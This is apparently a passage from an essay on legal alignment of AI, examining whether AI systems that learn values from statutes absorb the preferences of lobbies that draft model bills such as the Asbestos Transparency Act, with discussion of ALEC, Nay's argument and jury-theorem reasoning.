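# Whether Grounding AI Values in Statutes Imports the Preferences of Organized Interests

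## How bills are written and how legal texts reach AI systems

Legal alignment is the design of AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Part of its appeal is the idea that statutes, the laws a legislature enacts, record what a society collectively judges right. But outside groups draft many of those laws. In 2019, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that the Asbestos Transparency Act began as a text from an industry-supported organization and became law in 12 US states. The act makes people with an asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. An AI system that learns values from statutes might also pick up the preferences of the groups that wrote them.

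### From an idea to a statute

A bill is the text of a proposed law that a legislature has not yet enacted. In most US states, a legislator, called the sponsor, asks for a draft, and lawyers in a drafting office write it. The sponsor introduces the bill, a committee holds hearings on it and may amend it, and the full chamber may amend it again before voting. The bill then goes through the same steps in the second chamber (Nebraska has only one), and the governor signs or vetoes the result. Organized interests are companies, trade associations, unions, advocacy groups and similar bodies that act collectively to shape policy. They can supply wording whenever a bill is being drafted or amended, if a legislator lets them.

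The earliest chance comes with the sponsor's request. In Pennsylvania, a member first submits a written idea to the Legislative Reference Bureau, the legislature's drafting agency, according to Temple University's guide to the state's law. The idea may come from someone else. Joe Haveman, a Republican state senator in Michigan, told the 2019 investigation's reporters that a lobbyist had approached him about a bill to shield one company, Crown Cork & Seal, from asbestos liability, and that he agreed with it when he saw a draft. "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it," he said. Michael Watson, a Mississippi state senator, described a looser kind of request to the Center for Public Integrity and its partners. He gives the legislature's attorneys a list of issues, tells them that other states must have boilerplate on the subject, and asks them to put the good pieces together. Malaise, a senior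 attorney among Wisconsin's drafters, recommended a milder version of this practice in *Submitting Drafting Instructions, Overview of Drafting Process, and Jacketing a Bill*, advising legislators to look for ideas in other states' laws, federal laws and model laws.

Outside text can also enter bills through the drafting office. Vincent DeLiberato, who directed Pennsylvania's drafting bureau, told the investigation that the bureau frequently copies directly from model legislation, though the legislator decides whether to use the result. *Laws and bills of other states*, a section of the drafting manual in the Pennsylvania Code, lets drafters start from the text of a state that has handled a similar request and change it throughout to fit Pennsylvania's statutes and terminology. In March 2017, the office of Wisconsin Assembly Speaker Robin Vos emailed the Campus Free Speech Act to the legislature's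 nonpartisan legal staff and asked for it to be "drafted as stated." The Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona, had written the act for use across the country. In *Drafter's Note*, Kahler (2013), an attorney in Wisconsin's drafting office, assured a requester that a draft left out no provision of "the model legislation" and only grouped related provisions together.

None of this breaches the offices' neutrality, which consists in serving every legislator's purposes without judging them. The Montana Legislative Services Division (2025) describes its drafter as "an impartial technician" who turns a legislator's objectives into clear language, and the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Requests for drafting bills and amendments* requires the drafting office to make each bill conform to the purposes that the requester states. Drafters do screen proposals. Those in the Oregon Office of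 the Legislative Counsel, for instance, check whether an idea would violate the state or federal constitution. But these duties give a drafter no reason to reject a text because a trade association wrote it. Sometimes the outside author even takes part in the discussions. Oregon drafters discuss the idea with the member or with people the member designates, and LegiSource's *How a Bill Becomes a…Bill! An Inside View of Drafting* mentions that Colorado drafters sometimes receive draft language along with the request.

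A bill's co-sponsors may know less about it than its drafter does. Members of the Pennsylvania House recruit co-sponsors with short memos that summarize a bill but do not include its text or name its author. Thomas Murt, a moderate Republican member, was stunned to learn from the 2019 investigation that he had put his name to 72 bills with copied text, more than any other state legislator, though he was the primary sponsor of only one. Meyer (2019), in *Episode 27*, a Pennsylvania public-radio podcast, pointed out that the published figures do not show who was the primary sponsor of the most such bills, which would be a better guide to who was introducing them.

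After a bill is introduced, outside text can still enter it by amendment, either in committee, while a small group of legislators studies the bill, or on the floor, before the whole chamber. Both kinds of amendment need drafting, and lobbyists have access to the drafters. The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *OLLS Guidelines for Working with Lobbyists*, which cover requests for bills and amendments, require staff to help a waiting legislator before a lobbyist, even one sent by another legislator. Section 10-2-501 of the Arkansas code, which appears in PocketLaw's *Preparation*, lets legislators file a written notice that forbids staff to draft any bill or amendment for them on a registered lobbyist's instructions without their direct approval. This right would be unnecessary if lobbyists never gave drafting instructions. These rules don't show how often lobbyists do so, or whether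 more of their wording enters in committee or on the floor.

Committees also hear witnesses, who may come from the organization that wrote the bill. When a Colorado committee took up the Asbestos Transparency Act in 2017, the sponsor relied on experts to explain it. One was Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chaired the civil justice task force at the organization behind the model bill and was also a paid consultant for an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. The sponsor later said he had not known about Behrens's connection to the Chamber. Even with this support, Colorado's legislators rejected the bill that year and the next.

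When a bill passes, the printed statute does not record who first wrote it, so anyone who collects statutes as data gets the text without its drafting history. Wisconsin is unusually open because it publishes the drafting file for each bill, online from 1999 onward. But according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Drafting Files* page, a file is mainly meant to document that the drafter followed the legislator's instructions, and its contents vary widely.

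### Who writes model bills

A model bill is a ready-made text that an outside body writes for legislators in many states to introduce. The 2019 investigation found at least 10,000 near-copies of model bills over eight years, and the models came from a variety of groups. The best known is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes limited government and free markets. ALICE and the State Innovation Exchange do similar work on the liberal side. Murt's one bill as primary sponsor, a ban on smoking in workplaces, came from the State Innovation Exchange. Other groups focus on a single issue. ProEnglish promotes bills to make English a state's official language, and the American Federation for Children promotes bills on school choice. Companies can work through any of these groups. Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, approached the Goldwater Institute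 about access to experimental drugs, and the chain's consultant coined the name of the model bill that followed, "Right to Try."

Some writers of model bills have no industry or cause to advance. The Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that gives states research and policy guidance, produced models that legislators copied more often than ALEC's. The Uniform Law Commission, which is older and more formal, dates from 1892 and consists of more than 300 unpaid lawyers appointed by the states, according to its *About Us* page. It aims to make laws consistent between states, so that the rules for a sale or a custody order do not change from one state to the next. Its most famous product is the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted at least in part.

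*Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021) describes how the Commission works. Bar associations, government bodies, industry groups or the commissioners themselves propose a project. A study committee researches it, and if the Commission's leadership approves, a drafting committee starts work with a hired expert, usually a law professor, as the main writer. The process generally takes at least three years. Meetings are open, affected industries send observers who take part, and the Commission tries to avoid politically controversial subjects. Wisconsin has enacted 147 of the Commission's uniform or model acts since 1983. Organized interests take part in this process too, though it is very different from a lobbyist drafting a bill. In 2011 the Commission withdrew its revision of two parts of the commercial code after industry had opposed it for eight years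 and no state had enacted it. Because states also copy wording from the Commission, identical wording in 40 states is weak evidence of lobbying until one knows who wrote it.

ALEC brings companies and state legislators together to develop model bills. Conservative activists founded it in 1973, and nearly a third of all state legislators now belong, alongside companies, think tanks and foundations. Members work in task forces, each covering an area such as tax, energy or civil justice. Each task force has a public chair, usually a legislator, and a private chair, typically from industry. Its members discuss a draft and vote on it. If the draft passes and ALEC's board approves it, ALEC publishes it as a model for legislators to take back to their states.

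How much say the companies have is disputed. ALEC's *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026) stresses that only elected officials can introduce a proposal and that a board made up solely of elected officials approves every model. Its marketing chief, Bill Meierling, told reporters in 2019 that many proposals fail at the board. Even if all of this is true, companies can still have a great deal of power. The official who introduces a text may not have written it. In *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (2014), the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez quotes ALEC's own policy director as saying that outside sources, companies and attorneys write most of the bills. ALEC's *Telecommunications and Information Technology Task Force Meeting Minutes* (2010) record a model bill passing "both the private and public sector," which suggests that the two groups vote separately. If so, a majority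 of the corporate members can stop a draft that most legislators want, a power probably best described as a veto. Hertel-Fernandez cites New York Times reporting, based on minutes of such meetings, that this has happened. Companies have no vote on the board, but they do advise it. ALEC's *Leadership* page for 2026 lists a private-sector council with members from the US Chamber of Commerce, State Farm, Koch and the American Bail Coalition.

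Companies also provide nearly all of ALEC's funding. According to Hertel-Fernandez, annual dues in 2014 were $7,000 to $25,000 for a company and $50 for a legislator. ALEC's membership brochure (2024), which includes a form last revised in 2017, lists the same range for companies, plus $5,000 for each task force, which buys one voting representative. Legislators now pay $200 for two years, according to ALEC's *Legislative Membership* page. On its *Private Sector Membership* page, ALEC lists no prices but promises "a seat at the table."

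### How law enters an AI system

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys several routes by which statutes reach AI systems. The first is pretraining, in which a language model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. That collection already includes court opinions, legislation, patents and legal treatises, and developers could add more legal texts or repeat the existing ones. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a statute's text as it would any other, without being instructed to obey it.

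Developers then write down how they want the system to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec requires, among other things, compliance with applicable law. The first version of Anthropic's constitution, from 2023, borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, so a text that one company's lawyers wrote to protect that company has already served as a source of values for an AI system. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised constitution no longer does this.

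A written specification shapes an AI system through feedback during further training. Human raters or another AI model judge the system's answers against the specification, and the training adjusts the system toward answers that score well. Law enters this process whenever the specification mentions it. It could enter more directly if developers paid people with legal training to label proposed actions as lawful or unlawful, as Kolt and colleagues suggest.

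Law can also shape a finished system's behavior while people are using it. A company that deploys a system can put a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions the system receives before any user's request. Filters can block requests or answers that fall into prohibited categories. Meta's Llama Guard uses categories with a legal basis, including violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. The system can also look up the law. In one of the survey's examples, an AI agent building a website checks the license on each piece of content before using it. Looked-up law is easier to keep current, because people can remove a repealed statute from a database the same day, while a trained model keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

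### Statutes as evidence and statutes as commands

Whichever of these routes a statute takes, a system can use it in two ways. It can read the statute as evidence of what a society values, or it can obey the statute as a command because it is valid law, whatever values it expresses.

If a man with mesothelioma, the cancer that asbestos causes, lives in a state with the Asbestos Transparency Act, he might ask an AI system for help with his claim. A system that treats the Act as a command tells him to go to the trust first because the law requires it, and who drafted the Act makes no difference to that advice. A system that treats the Act as evidence also infers something about what people in his state think is fair, perhaps that a dying claimant can reasonably wait while a company protects itself from paying too much. It may then apply that inference to disputes that no statute covers. Who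 drafted the Act matters a lot to the inference, because the text may show what insurers and defendants wanted more than what the public or its representatives believed. Preference import is the extent to which a system that learns values from statutes gives organized interests more weight than a fair record of collective judgment would. It is mainly a risk of using statutes as evidence.

Arguments for legal alignment often support using law both as a set of commands and as evidence of what people value. Kolt and colleagues mostly treat it as commands. For example, a legally aligned system would avoid fraud when marketing a product, just as a human seller must. But they also describe legal rules as "society's best attempt to resolve disagreements," which fits either use. A settlement can deserve obedience from people who think it wrong, which is a reason to treat it as a command. The claim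 that it also reveals what those people value needs separate support.

The two uses cannot be fully separated in practice. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system must refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery, so even a system built to obey the law needs some values from elsewhere. Statutes are also often unclear, and one established way to apply an unclear statute is to ask what purpose it serves. A system built only to obey would then be reading the statute for values.

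## The argument that statutes record collective moral judgment

A statute is evidence of what people value only if something ties its content to their values. *Law Informs Code* (Nay 2023) argues that democratic lawmaking provides that tie. John Nay, then a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, wanted to align AI systems with society as a whole as well as with their individual users. An assistant that faithfully serves its owner may harm other people in doing so, so it also needs limits on what it does to them. Setting those limits requires deciding whose views count, how to find them out and how to combine them. Nay argues that democracies already do all this when they make law, and that AI developers should use the result instead of inventing a substitute.

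Nay thinks the alternatives to statutes are worse. Philosophers do not agree on an ethical theory, and if a company picked one anyway, the public would have no procedure for changing it. Surveys of moral opinion go out of date quickly and have no authority. Legislatures, however, revise the law in public, and citizens who dislike a law can complain to their representatives. These are mostly points about authority, and a law can have authority but still be a poor guide to what citizens value, so Nay needs a further argument to show that statutes reflect citizens' values.

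### Four premises about legislators and voters

The argument is in Part IV of the article, and it comes down to four premises:

1. Legislators gain votes by enacting laws that match citizens' attitudes.
2. Legislators know those attitudes better than polls do.
3. The text that legislators enact expresses those attitudes.
4. A machine can learn the attitudes from the text.

Nay's argument is mainly about statutes. He thinks court opinions are better for teaching a system how to apply a rule to a case. In one of his examples, a ban on employment discrimination against LGBT workers may show that people widely disapprove of such discrimination. In others, the Endangered Species Act reflects a view of how humans should treat nature, and a ban on using a phone while driving indicates how dangerous legislators believe it to be. Nay accepts that some statutes carry no such message. For example, a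 law about which side of the road to drive on only coordinates drivers.

Nay mentions organized interests in a single subordinate clause, conceding that special interest groups can influence the legislative process but maintaining that legislation is still "largely reflective of citizen beliefs." He supports this by quoting the law professor Richard McAdams: "legislators gain by enacting legislation corresponding to actual attitudes (and actual future votes)." This establishes that legislators have an incentive to follow public opinion, but not that it is stronger than their other incentives. Nay gives no figures there for how often statutes and opinion agree, though political scientists have tried to measure this.

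The premise about polls also relies on McAdams. Nay calls polls the second-best source of citizens' attitudes because they are not available at the local level, cover only mainstream issues and give different results when the wording or sampling changes. Legislators, by contrast, "risk their jobs by defying public opinion or simply guessing wrong about it." A statute is therefore a "handy aggregation of the polling data" that legislators relied on, weighted by their expert judgment of each poll's reliability.

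These two premises are hard to hold at once. If statutes are better than polls because they cover questions too obscure for pollsters, their advantage is on the questions where voters are least likely to punish a legislator for misjudging public opinion. Probably few people in the 12 states with the Asbestos Transparency Act had any opinion about whether a cancer patient should approach a compensation trust before suing a company, so a sponsor who misjudged the public's view risked very little. The electoral threat is real on a subject like gun control, but pollsters already ask about it often.

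The premise that the text expresses citizens' attitudes is also doubtful, because legislators vote on whole bills. A bill can pass because of a popular title or one popular clause, even if it contains dozens of other clauses that no voter has thought about. A system that learns from the text learns from those clauses too.

Readers questioned whether a machine can learn attitudes from legal text when Nay summarized the project in a 2022 forum post, *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics*. One commenter objected that whether a directive can be understood depends on who reads it, and that legislators write for humans. Language models have become much better at legal tasks since then, as Kolt and colleagues describe, so comprehension is probably the smaller worry now. Another commenter suggested that law tends to deal with matters on which people's interests conflict, and may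 miss values so obvious that nobody fights over them. Nay agreed and said that law would need to be supplemented with other sources of values. If the second commenter is right, statutes also give the most coverage to subjects on which somebody had a reason to lobby.

Nay acknowledges in the article's abstract that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power," and the article leaves open how much weight each statute should get. Its conclusion recommends reducing regulatory capture and illegal lobbying so that law expresses citizens' views more faithfully. But the recommendation doesn't cover legal lobbying. A trade association that hands a legislator a finished bill usually breaks no law, so the model bills in circulation today would survive even if governments followed Nay's advice in full.

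*Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, a 2025 chapter by Nay, repeats the "largely reflective" sentence word for word, with the same quotation from McAdams as support. Nay still concedes that law reflects the structure of political power, but leaves out the earlier article's call to reduce capture and illegal lobbying and its warning that polarized governments might produce laws that represent citizens poorly. The chapter therefore keeps the premise with less discussion of what could make it false, though Nay may simply have cut these passages for length, since the chapter is far shorter than the article.

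### Legislation as a signal of attitudes

McAdams instead tried to explain how a law can change behavior apart from any threat of punishment, first in *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) and later in a book, *The Expressive Powers of Law*. *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of one of his talks, includes his example of a one-way sign. A driver would be foolish to ignore the sign even if police never enforced it, because other drivers have seen it too and will be coming the other way. Law can also work by giving people information about risks or about what others think. A smoker who hears that the city has banned smoking in restaurants may conclude that most people nearby dislike the smoke, and put the cigarette out to avoid their disapproval.

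The smoker treats the ban as a signal that most residents favor it. The strength of that signal depends on how much more likely the city council is to enact a ban when most residents favor one than when most oppose it. Suppose the smoker initially thinks these two cases equally likely, and that the council would enact a ban with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. After hearing of the ban, the smoker should think it 80% likely that most residents favor it, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

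The probability of a ban rises if an organized group wants it and can get it enacted half the time, whatever residents think. It becomes 0.9 if most residents favor the ban and 0.6 if most oppose it. The same calculation, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), now gives a 60% chance that most residents favor the ban, so the ban is still evidence of their attitudes, but much weaker. A smoker who doesn't know about the group will still put the chance at 80%. An AI system that learns only from the text of the ban will make the same 20-point error, which is a small case of preference import.

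Lobbying for a bill makes an enacted law weaker evidence of what most residents want, whereas blocking bills weakens the evidence from the absence of a law. If a tobacco company can stop the ban half the time, whatever residents think, the two probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.1. When a ban passes anyway, the chance that most residents wanted it is still 80%, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. But when a city rejects a ban, the chance that most residents wanted one is 40%, compared with 20% without the company's interference.

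McAdams's theory has some explanatory power even if the signal is weak, as long as people shift their beliefs somewhat when a law passes. But Nay wants statutes to serve as a "knowledge base" of a society's values, and a signal that can nudge a smoker may not be good enough for that purpose.

Nay's 2025 chapter borrows an image from the sociology of finance and calls law both an engine and a camera, meaning that it both shapes and records society. Bilz and Nadler (2009) write in *Law, Psychology & Morality* that public interest groups devote considerable resources to changing the law in the hope of changing what people think is right, as well as what they do. If such a group succeeds, its statute and public opinion will agree a few years later. A researcher who then compared the two would count the statute as support for Nay's premise, even though the public's preference followed the group's.

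### How much agreement among legislatures proves

A single statute may mislead, but perhaps the errors cancel out across many legislators and many states. This hope rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. Edelman's *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* states that a majority vote will almost surely be correct if the group is large enough and each voter is more likely than not to vote correctly. In its classic form, the theorem also requires the votes to be independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes results of this kind as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions.

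If three independent legislatures each have a 0.6 chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. With 51 independent legislatures, the majority is right about 93% of the time. But if each of the 51 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 7% of the time.

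*The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law* (Dharmapala and McAdams, 2003) applies the theorem to a single legislature. Each legislator may know no more than an ordinary citizen, but each has some private information, and under the right conditions voting combines that information into a better decision than any one legislator could make. A citizen who sees the legislature ban smoking in public places can therefore reasonably conclude that smoke is more harmful than he had thought, and change his habits without any threat of a fine. The basic model assumes that legislators vote sincerely, but the paper also considers lobbying and legislators who vote strategically or want to be seen taking a position.

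Copying removes the accuracy gained by combining many independent judgments. If all 51 legislatures adopt the text of one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, and the other 50 enactments add no evidence. Partial copying also lowers accuracy. Suppose 12 of the 51 copy a single source, the number that enacted the Asbestos Transparency Act, while the other 39 judge for themselves, each with 60% accuracy. The majority is then right about 70% of the time, compared with 93% if all 51 judge independently. If 20 copy, the figure falls to about 60%, because a bloc of 20 nearly always decides the result.

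Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated evidence is worth. If n legislatures make judgments and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for perfect copying, they count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 50 legislatures and r = 0.2, the answer is 50 / 10.8, or about 4.6. Adding more legislatures barely helps, since at that correlation even an infinite number would count as only five. The formula strictly applies to averages, so for majority votes it is a rough guide, but a majority of five independent legislatures that are each right 60% of the time is right about 68% of the time. Nobody should take r = 0.2 as an estimate for American states. It is there to show that a modest correlation is enough to shrink 50 apparent confirmations to a handful.

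Legislatures can also make the same mistakes without copying each other's text. Edelman argues that the theorem's mathematics is sound but its meaning for law depends on the probability model behind the phrase "more likely than not to vote correctly." Suppose no lobby cares about 60% of questions, and each legislature gets those right with probability 0.8. On the other 40%, an industry campaigns hard in every state, and the probability drops to 0.3. Each legislature is right 60% of the time overall. The majority of the 51 legislatures is almost always right on the questions without lobbying and almost never right on the rest, so it too is right only about 60% of the time. On the lobbied questions, adding more states makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

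Copying is not bad in itself, since a legislature does better to copy a good source than to write something worse. If the source is right 90% of the time, 51 copies of it are also right 90% of the time, which is nearly as good as a majority vote of 51 independent judgments that are each right 60% of the time. The Uniform Law Commission may be such a source on commercial law. The mistake is to count its 51 copies as 51 separate opinions. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking*, a reply to the legal scholar Saul Levmore, reaches a related conclusion about courts, that the theorem has little or no role where judges deliberate together and expect their rulings to set precedent, and that it suits low-level decisions that nobody will treat as precedent. Legislators also deliberate, and they know that other states may borrow their work.

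A further difficulty in using the theorem to support Nay is that Dharmapala and McAdams are concerned with facts, such as whether smoke is harmful, on which a legislature can be right or wrong. Nay cites their article, among several others, for the claim that legislation expresses a great deal of information about citizens' values. Applying the theorem to values requires redefining "right" as "in agreement with what most citizens value" and asking whether legislators have independent information about that. They may not if statutes are aggregated polling data, as McAdams describes them, since many legislators will have read the same polls. The theorem also works best when legislators vote on their private judgment, whereas Nay's electoral premise works best when they set it aside and follow the voters.

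In the forum discussion of his project, Nay distinguished facts that a system could learn with enough evidence from details that are essentially random, such as a defendant's middle name. He counted citizens' preference between reducing climate risk and protecting endangered species as learnable, and concluded that it was useful to apply as much data as possible. That works if the errors in the data are independent. If 30 statutes on a subject derive from one trade association's draft, reading all 30 will make a system more confident but no more accurate.

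### Stronger and weaker claims for law

Nay claims that legislation is "largely reflective of citizen beliefs," which can be true even if lobbyists wrote some of it. The claim fails only if statutes written by lobbyists are numerous or dominate the subjects on which an AI system needs guidance.

In *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023), Jeffrey Johnston regards democratically developed law as essentially equivalent to consensus ethics, the shared values that people reach through rational consideration and negotiation. He wants AI systems to follow what people legislate instead of imitating what people do, since people often behave badly. He says that law reflects the wisdom of crowds, and that a minority, "however powerful, cannot game laws to achieve selfish ends."

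The asbestos act, with its industry-supported author, looks like a counterexample to Johnston's claim that a minority cannot get its way, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. Johnston might answer that legislators were free to refuse the act, as Colorado's did twice, and that those who agreed to it may have found the case for it persuasive. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim by allowing that a minority can get its way if it persuades a few hundred legislators.

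Johnston's paper makes the strong version difficult to defend. It lists corruption and "susceptibility to gaming" among the justified criticisms of legal systems, and it says that democratic law *should* reflect the agreement of a significant majority, which is an aim and not a finding. Johnston also defines law broadly enough to include leases, homeowners' association rules and software license agreements. A software company's lawyers write its license agreement by themselves, and most customers never read it, so it doesn't reflect the wisdom of crowds. The most charitable reading is that Johnston is describing the legal system he hopes to see, since he also argues that improving law should take priority over further AI development. In that case, the claim offers no reassurance about existing statutes.

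Kolt and colleagues argue that in a democracy under the rule of law, political institutions make legal rules through procedures that the community accepts as legitimate. People who will never agree on whether an act is right can often agree on whether it is lawful. The current alternative is for private companies to write the rules for their AI systems, mostly out of public view. Because this argument rests on how laws are made, it doesn't require statutes to match majority opinion. Evidence that they often don't would therefore seriously weaken Nay's argument but leave this one mostly intact.

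Kolt and colleagues' position also depends less on the content of the law. They call legal alignment a "lower bound" because law covers only a small part of what a community values, so obeying it is necessary but not sufficient for an AI system to behave well. This limits the harm that a lobbied statute can do. Suppose an industry persuades a legislature to repeal a duty to warn customers about a hazard. The repeal lowers the legal minimum, but a developer can still train a system to give the warning, because nothing in the law forbids it. A system that treated the repeal as evidence of values might conclude that people no longer care about being warned. The protection doesn't apply when a lobbied statute requires something, as the asbestos act does, because a system that obeys the law must then comply.

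In the survey, Kolt and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether a system should uphold a tax law that takes money from most of the population for the benefit of a few, if nobody has challenged its legality. They worry that AI systems could magnify biases already in the law, and that systems which choose which laws to follow would weaken the rule of law. They suggest international human rights as a possible check. Human rights law would help against persecution, but it offers little guidance on asbestos trusts or the details of a tax credit. They mention regulatory capture only briefly, as a parallel to the risk that AI systems will help write the laws that govern them.

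Lobbying can still damage the argument from legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues base that argument partly on lawmaking being transparent and accountable, which they say it is "at least in principle." Lobbying does not in itself breach these conditions, since Kolt and colleagues count communicating with legislators as public participation. Hidden authorship is more of a problem, because voters cannot easily hold anyone responsible for a text if they don't know where it came from. Sometimes their representatives don't know either, as with Thomas Murt in Pennsylvania.

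## When a lobby's draft counts as the legislature's judgment

Someone who agrees with Nay can accept that an industry-supported group wrote the Asbestos Transparency Act but think this doesn't matter. Legislatures in 12 states voted for the act, and on this view a vote makes any text the legislature's own judgment. Whether that is right depends on four questions that are easy to confuse: who wrote the words, who wanted the policy, who voted for it knowing what it would do, and who benefits from it.

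The answers often differ for a single bill. Melissa Melendez, a Republican in the California Assembly, told reporters from the Center for Public Integrity and its partners that she had a specific goal and then found a model bill to serve it. An outside group supplied the wording for a policy she already wanted. Joe Haveman of Michigan, by contrast, took up the Crown Cork & Seal bill because a lobbyist brought it to him. The group that writes a bill also may not be the one that benefits, since a charity may gain nothing from the health bill it wrote and a company can profit from a statute it had no part in.

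### The argument from endorsement

A contract binds the people who sign it even if their lawyers wrote it. Legislatures are arguably in the same position when they pass a lobby's draft. Nobody thinks that statutes express the moral views of the staff attorneys who draft them, and if a judgment belonged to whoever wrote the text, legislatures would have hardly any judgments of their own. Members can also amend or reject a draft, and most model bills do fail. Thomas Murt, the Pennsylvania legislator whose name was on 72 copied bills, asked in WHYY's *Pa. lawmaker cited by national investigation defends role as ‘copycat’ legislator* whether the source of a policy matters if it is good for Pennsylvania: "does it really matter where it comes from?"

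A lobby's authorship of a draft probably doesn't affect the statute's legal authority. *Beyond Legislative Intent* separates two ideas that people tend to merge, that a legislature exercises authority in creating a statute and that it thereby authors the statute's meaning. A legislature can exercise that authority by adopting a text someone else wrote. Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, quoted in Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, went further and held that a majority has agreed only on the final wording. The Law & Liberty essay objects that legislators also intend to change the law, and that the words only point to the change. On either view, the adopted text has full legal force, even if the members who voted for it had different reasons.

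*Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* also supports the contract comparison, since it counts the parties to a contract as lawmakers in a broad sense. Ordinary speakers usually aim to exchange information, but lawmakers issue "behavior-modifying stipulations." A stipulation can bind people without reporting what anyone believes. Two companies that agree to settle disputes in Delaware make a rule for themselves without claiming that Delaware's courts are the fairest.

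According to *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent*, words have no meaning without a communicative intention, but the intention may be "factual or fictive." A court can work with a fictional intention, but it won't help someone who wants to learn what real people value. *Authority, Democracy, and Legislative Intent (2024)* puts even less weight on what legislators had in mind. It argues that the considerations that give democratic law its moral authority require judges to enforce the public meaning of a clear text. If so, the asbestos act binds claimants even if no legislator who voted for it understood how the trusts work.

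A legislature's endorsement is enough to make a statute binding, whoever drafted it. But the statute is evidence of the legislators' judgment only if they would have voted differently had they judged its content differently. Comparing the lobby to a client's lawyer is also too generous, because the lawyer works for the client. A legislator who adopts a trade association's bill is often more like a tenant who signs a landlord's standard lease. The lease is binding, and signing it shows that the tenant preferred the apartment to no apartment, but it is very little evidence of whether the tenant thinks the late fees are fair.

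A yes vote is better evidence of a legislator's judgment when more of the members understand the bill, though the statute is equally valid however many do. The calculation for the smoking ban applies here too. Suppose a legislator who understands a bill votes for it with probability 0.8 if it fits her idea of what is right and 0.2 if it doesn't, while one who doesn't understand it votes yes with probability 0.6 either way, perhaps because a colleague asked. If all the members understand the bill, a yes vote from one picked at random raises the chance that it fits her idea of what is right from 50% to 80%. If only a quarter understand it, the chance rises to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.5), or about 57%.

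### What sponsors know about their bills

The best evidence on whether endorsement is informed comes from interviews with sponsors. In the main article of the 2019 investigation, the Center for Public Integrity and its partners report that USA TODAY interviewed more than 50 sponsors of model legislation. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill. Another 20 either didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Five insisted that a bill was their own work although several of its passages matched a model nearly word for word.

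A companion article from the Center for Public Integrity reports 44 interviews and describes them slightly differently. Most of the legislators who talked knew which organization had written their bill and had no qualms about copying it. A quarter couldn't recall where the idea had come from, and several more had signed on without realizing that an interest group had written the bill. These samples aren't random, because some legislators never returned the reporters' calls, and those with an embarrassing story had the most reason to avoid them.

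The interviews are also mostly about who wrote the bills, whereas the argument from endorsement depends on legislators understanding the content. A legislator can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Kay Khan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first said that she and a colleague had written her bill to tax sugary drinks in tiers. After a word with an aide, she said that the American Heart Association had "apparently" been helping in the background. She was wrong about who wrote the bill, but nothing in her account suggests that she misunderstood the tax. Jerry Sonnenberg, who sponsored the asbestos act in Colorado, knew that he hadn't written it, but he lacked a grasp of the subject. He said afterward that "someone with a better understanding of these types of issues" should carry the bill in future.

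Primary sponsors presumably know more about a bill than its co-sponsors do. Murt signed on to 6,017 bills from 2010 to early 2019, or around 650 a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. Rep. Murt is top supporter of controversial ‘model legislation’* (2019). The 72 copied bills were just over 1% of the total. He told the Inquirer that he doesn't ask who wrote his colleagues' bills, and he told WHYY that when people give him a bill, "we have to go through it very meticulously." Both can be true if he reads the bills he introduces and relies on memos for the rest, but no legislator could read 650 bills a year that carefully on top of their other work. Even the one copied bill he introduced himself, the workplace smoking ban, reached him indirectly. He said he modeled it on a state Senate bill and never had contact with the State Innovation Exchange, the group that wrote it.

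USA TODAY then gave Murt the list of all 72 bills, 13 of which had become law. After learning more about their effects, he said he would reconsider his support for two. One called for a constitutional convention to curb federal spending, and the other protected Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos liability. Murt said he would never support limiting asbestos victims' ability to sue, so anyone who had inferred his values from his signature on that bill would have got them backward. But he did not disown the other 70. A short memo may have told him enough about most of them, though a politician answering a reporter also has reasons to stand by his record.

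### Four kinds of borrowed law

Legislators introduced the asbestos act in at least 32 states from 2012 onward, and its title seems to have helped it gain support. Sonnenberg took it up at the urging of the Colorado Civil Justice League, which insurers supported, and said that transparency "helps all consumers." But the act delays lawsuits and does not make companies tell consumers which products contain asbestos. Mark Behrens, the lawyer who testified for it, told the Colorado committee that it only changed when a patient files a claim with a trust. But that claim can take months or even a year, and many people with mesothelioma die within a year of diagnosis. Their families can still sue, but for far less money.

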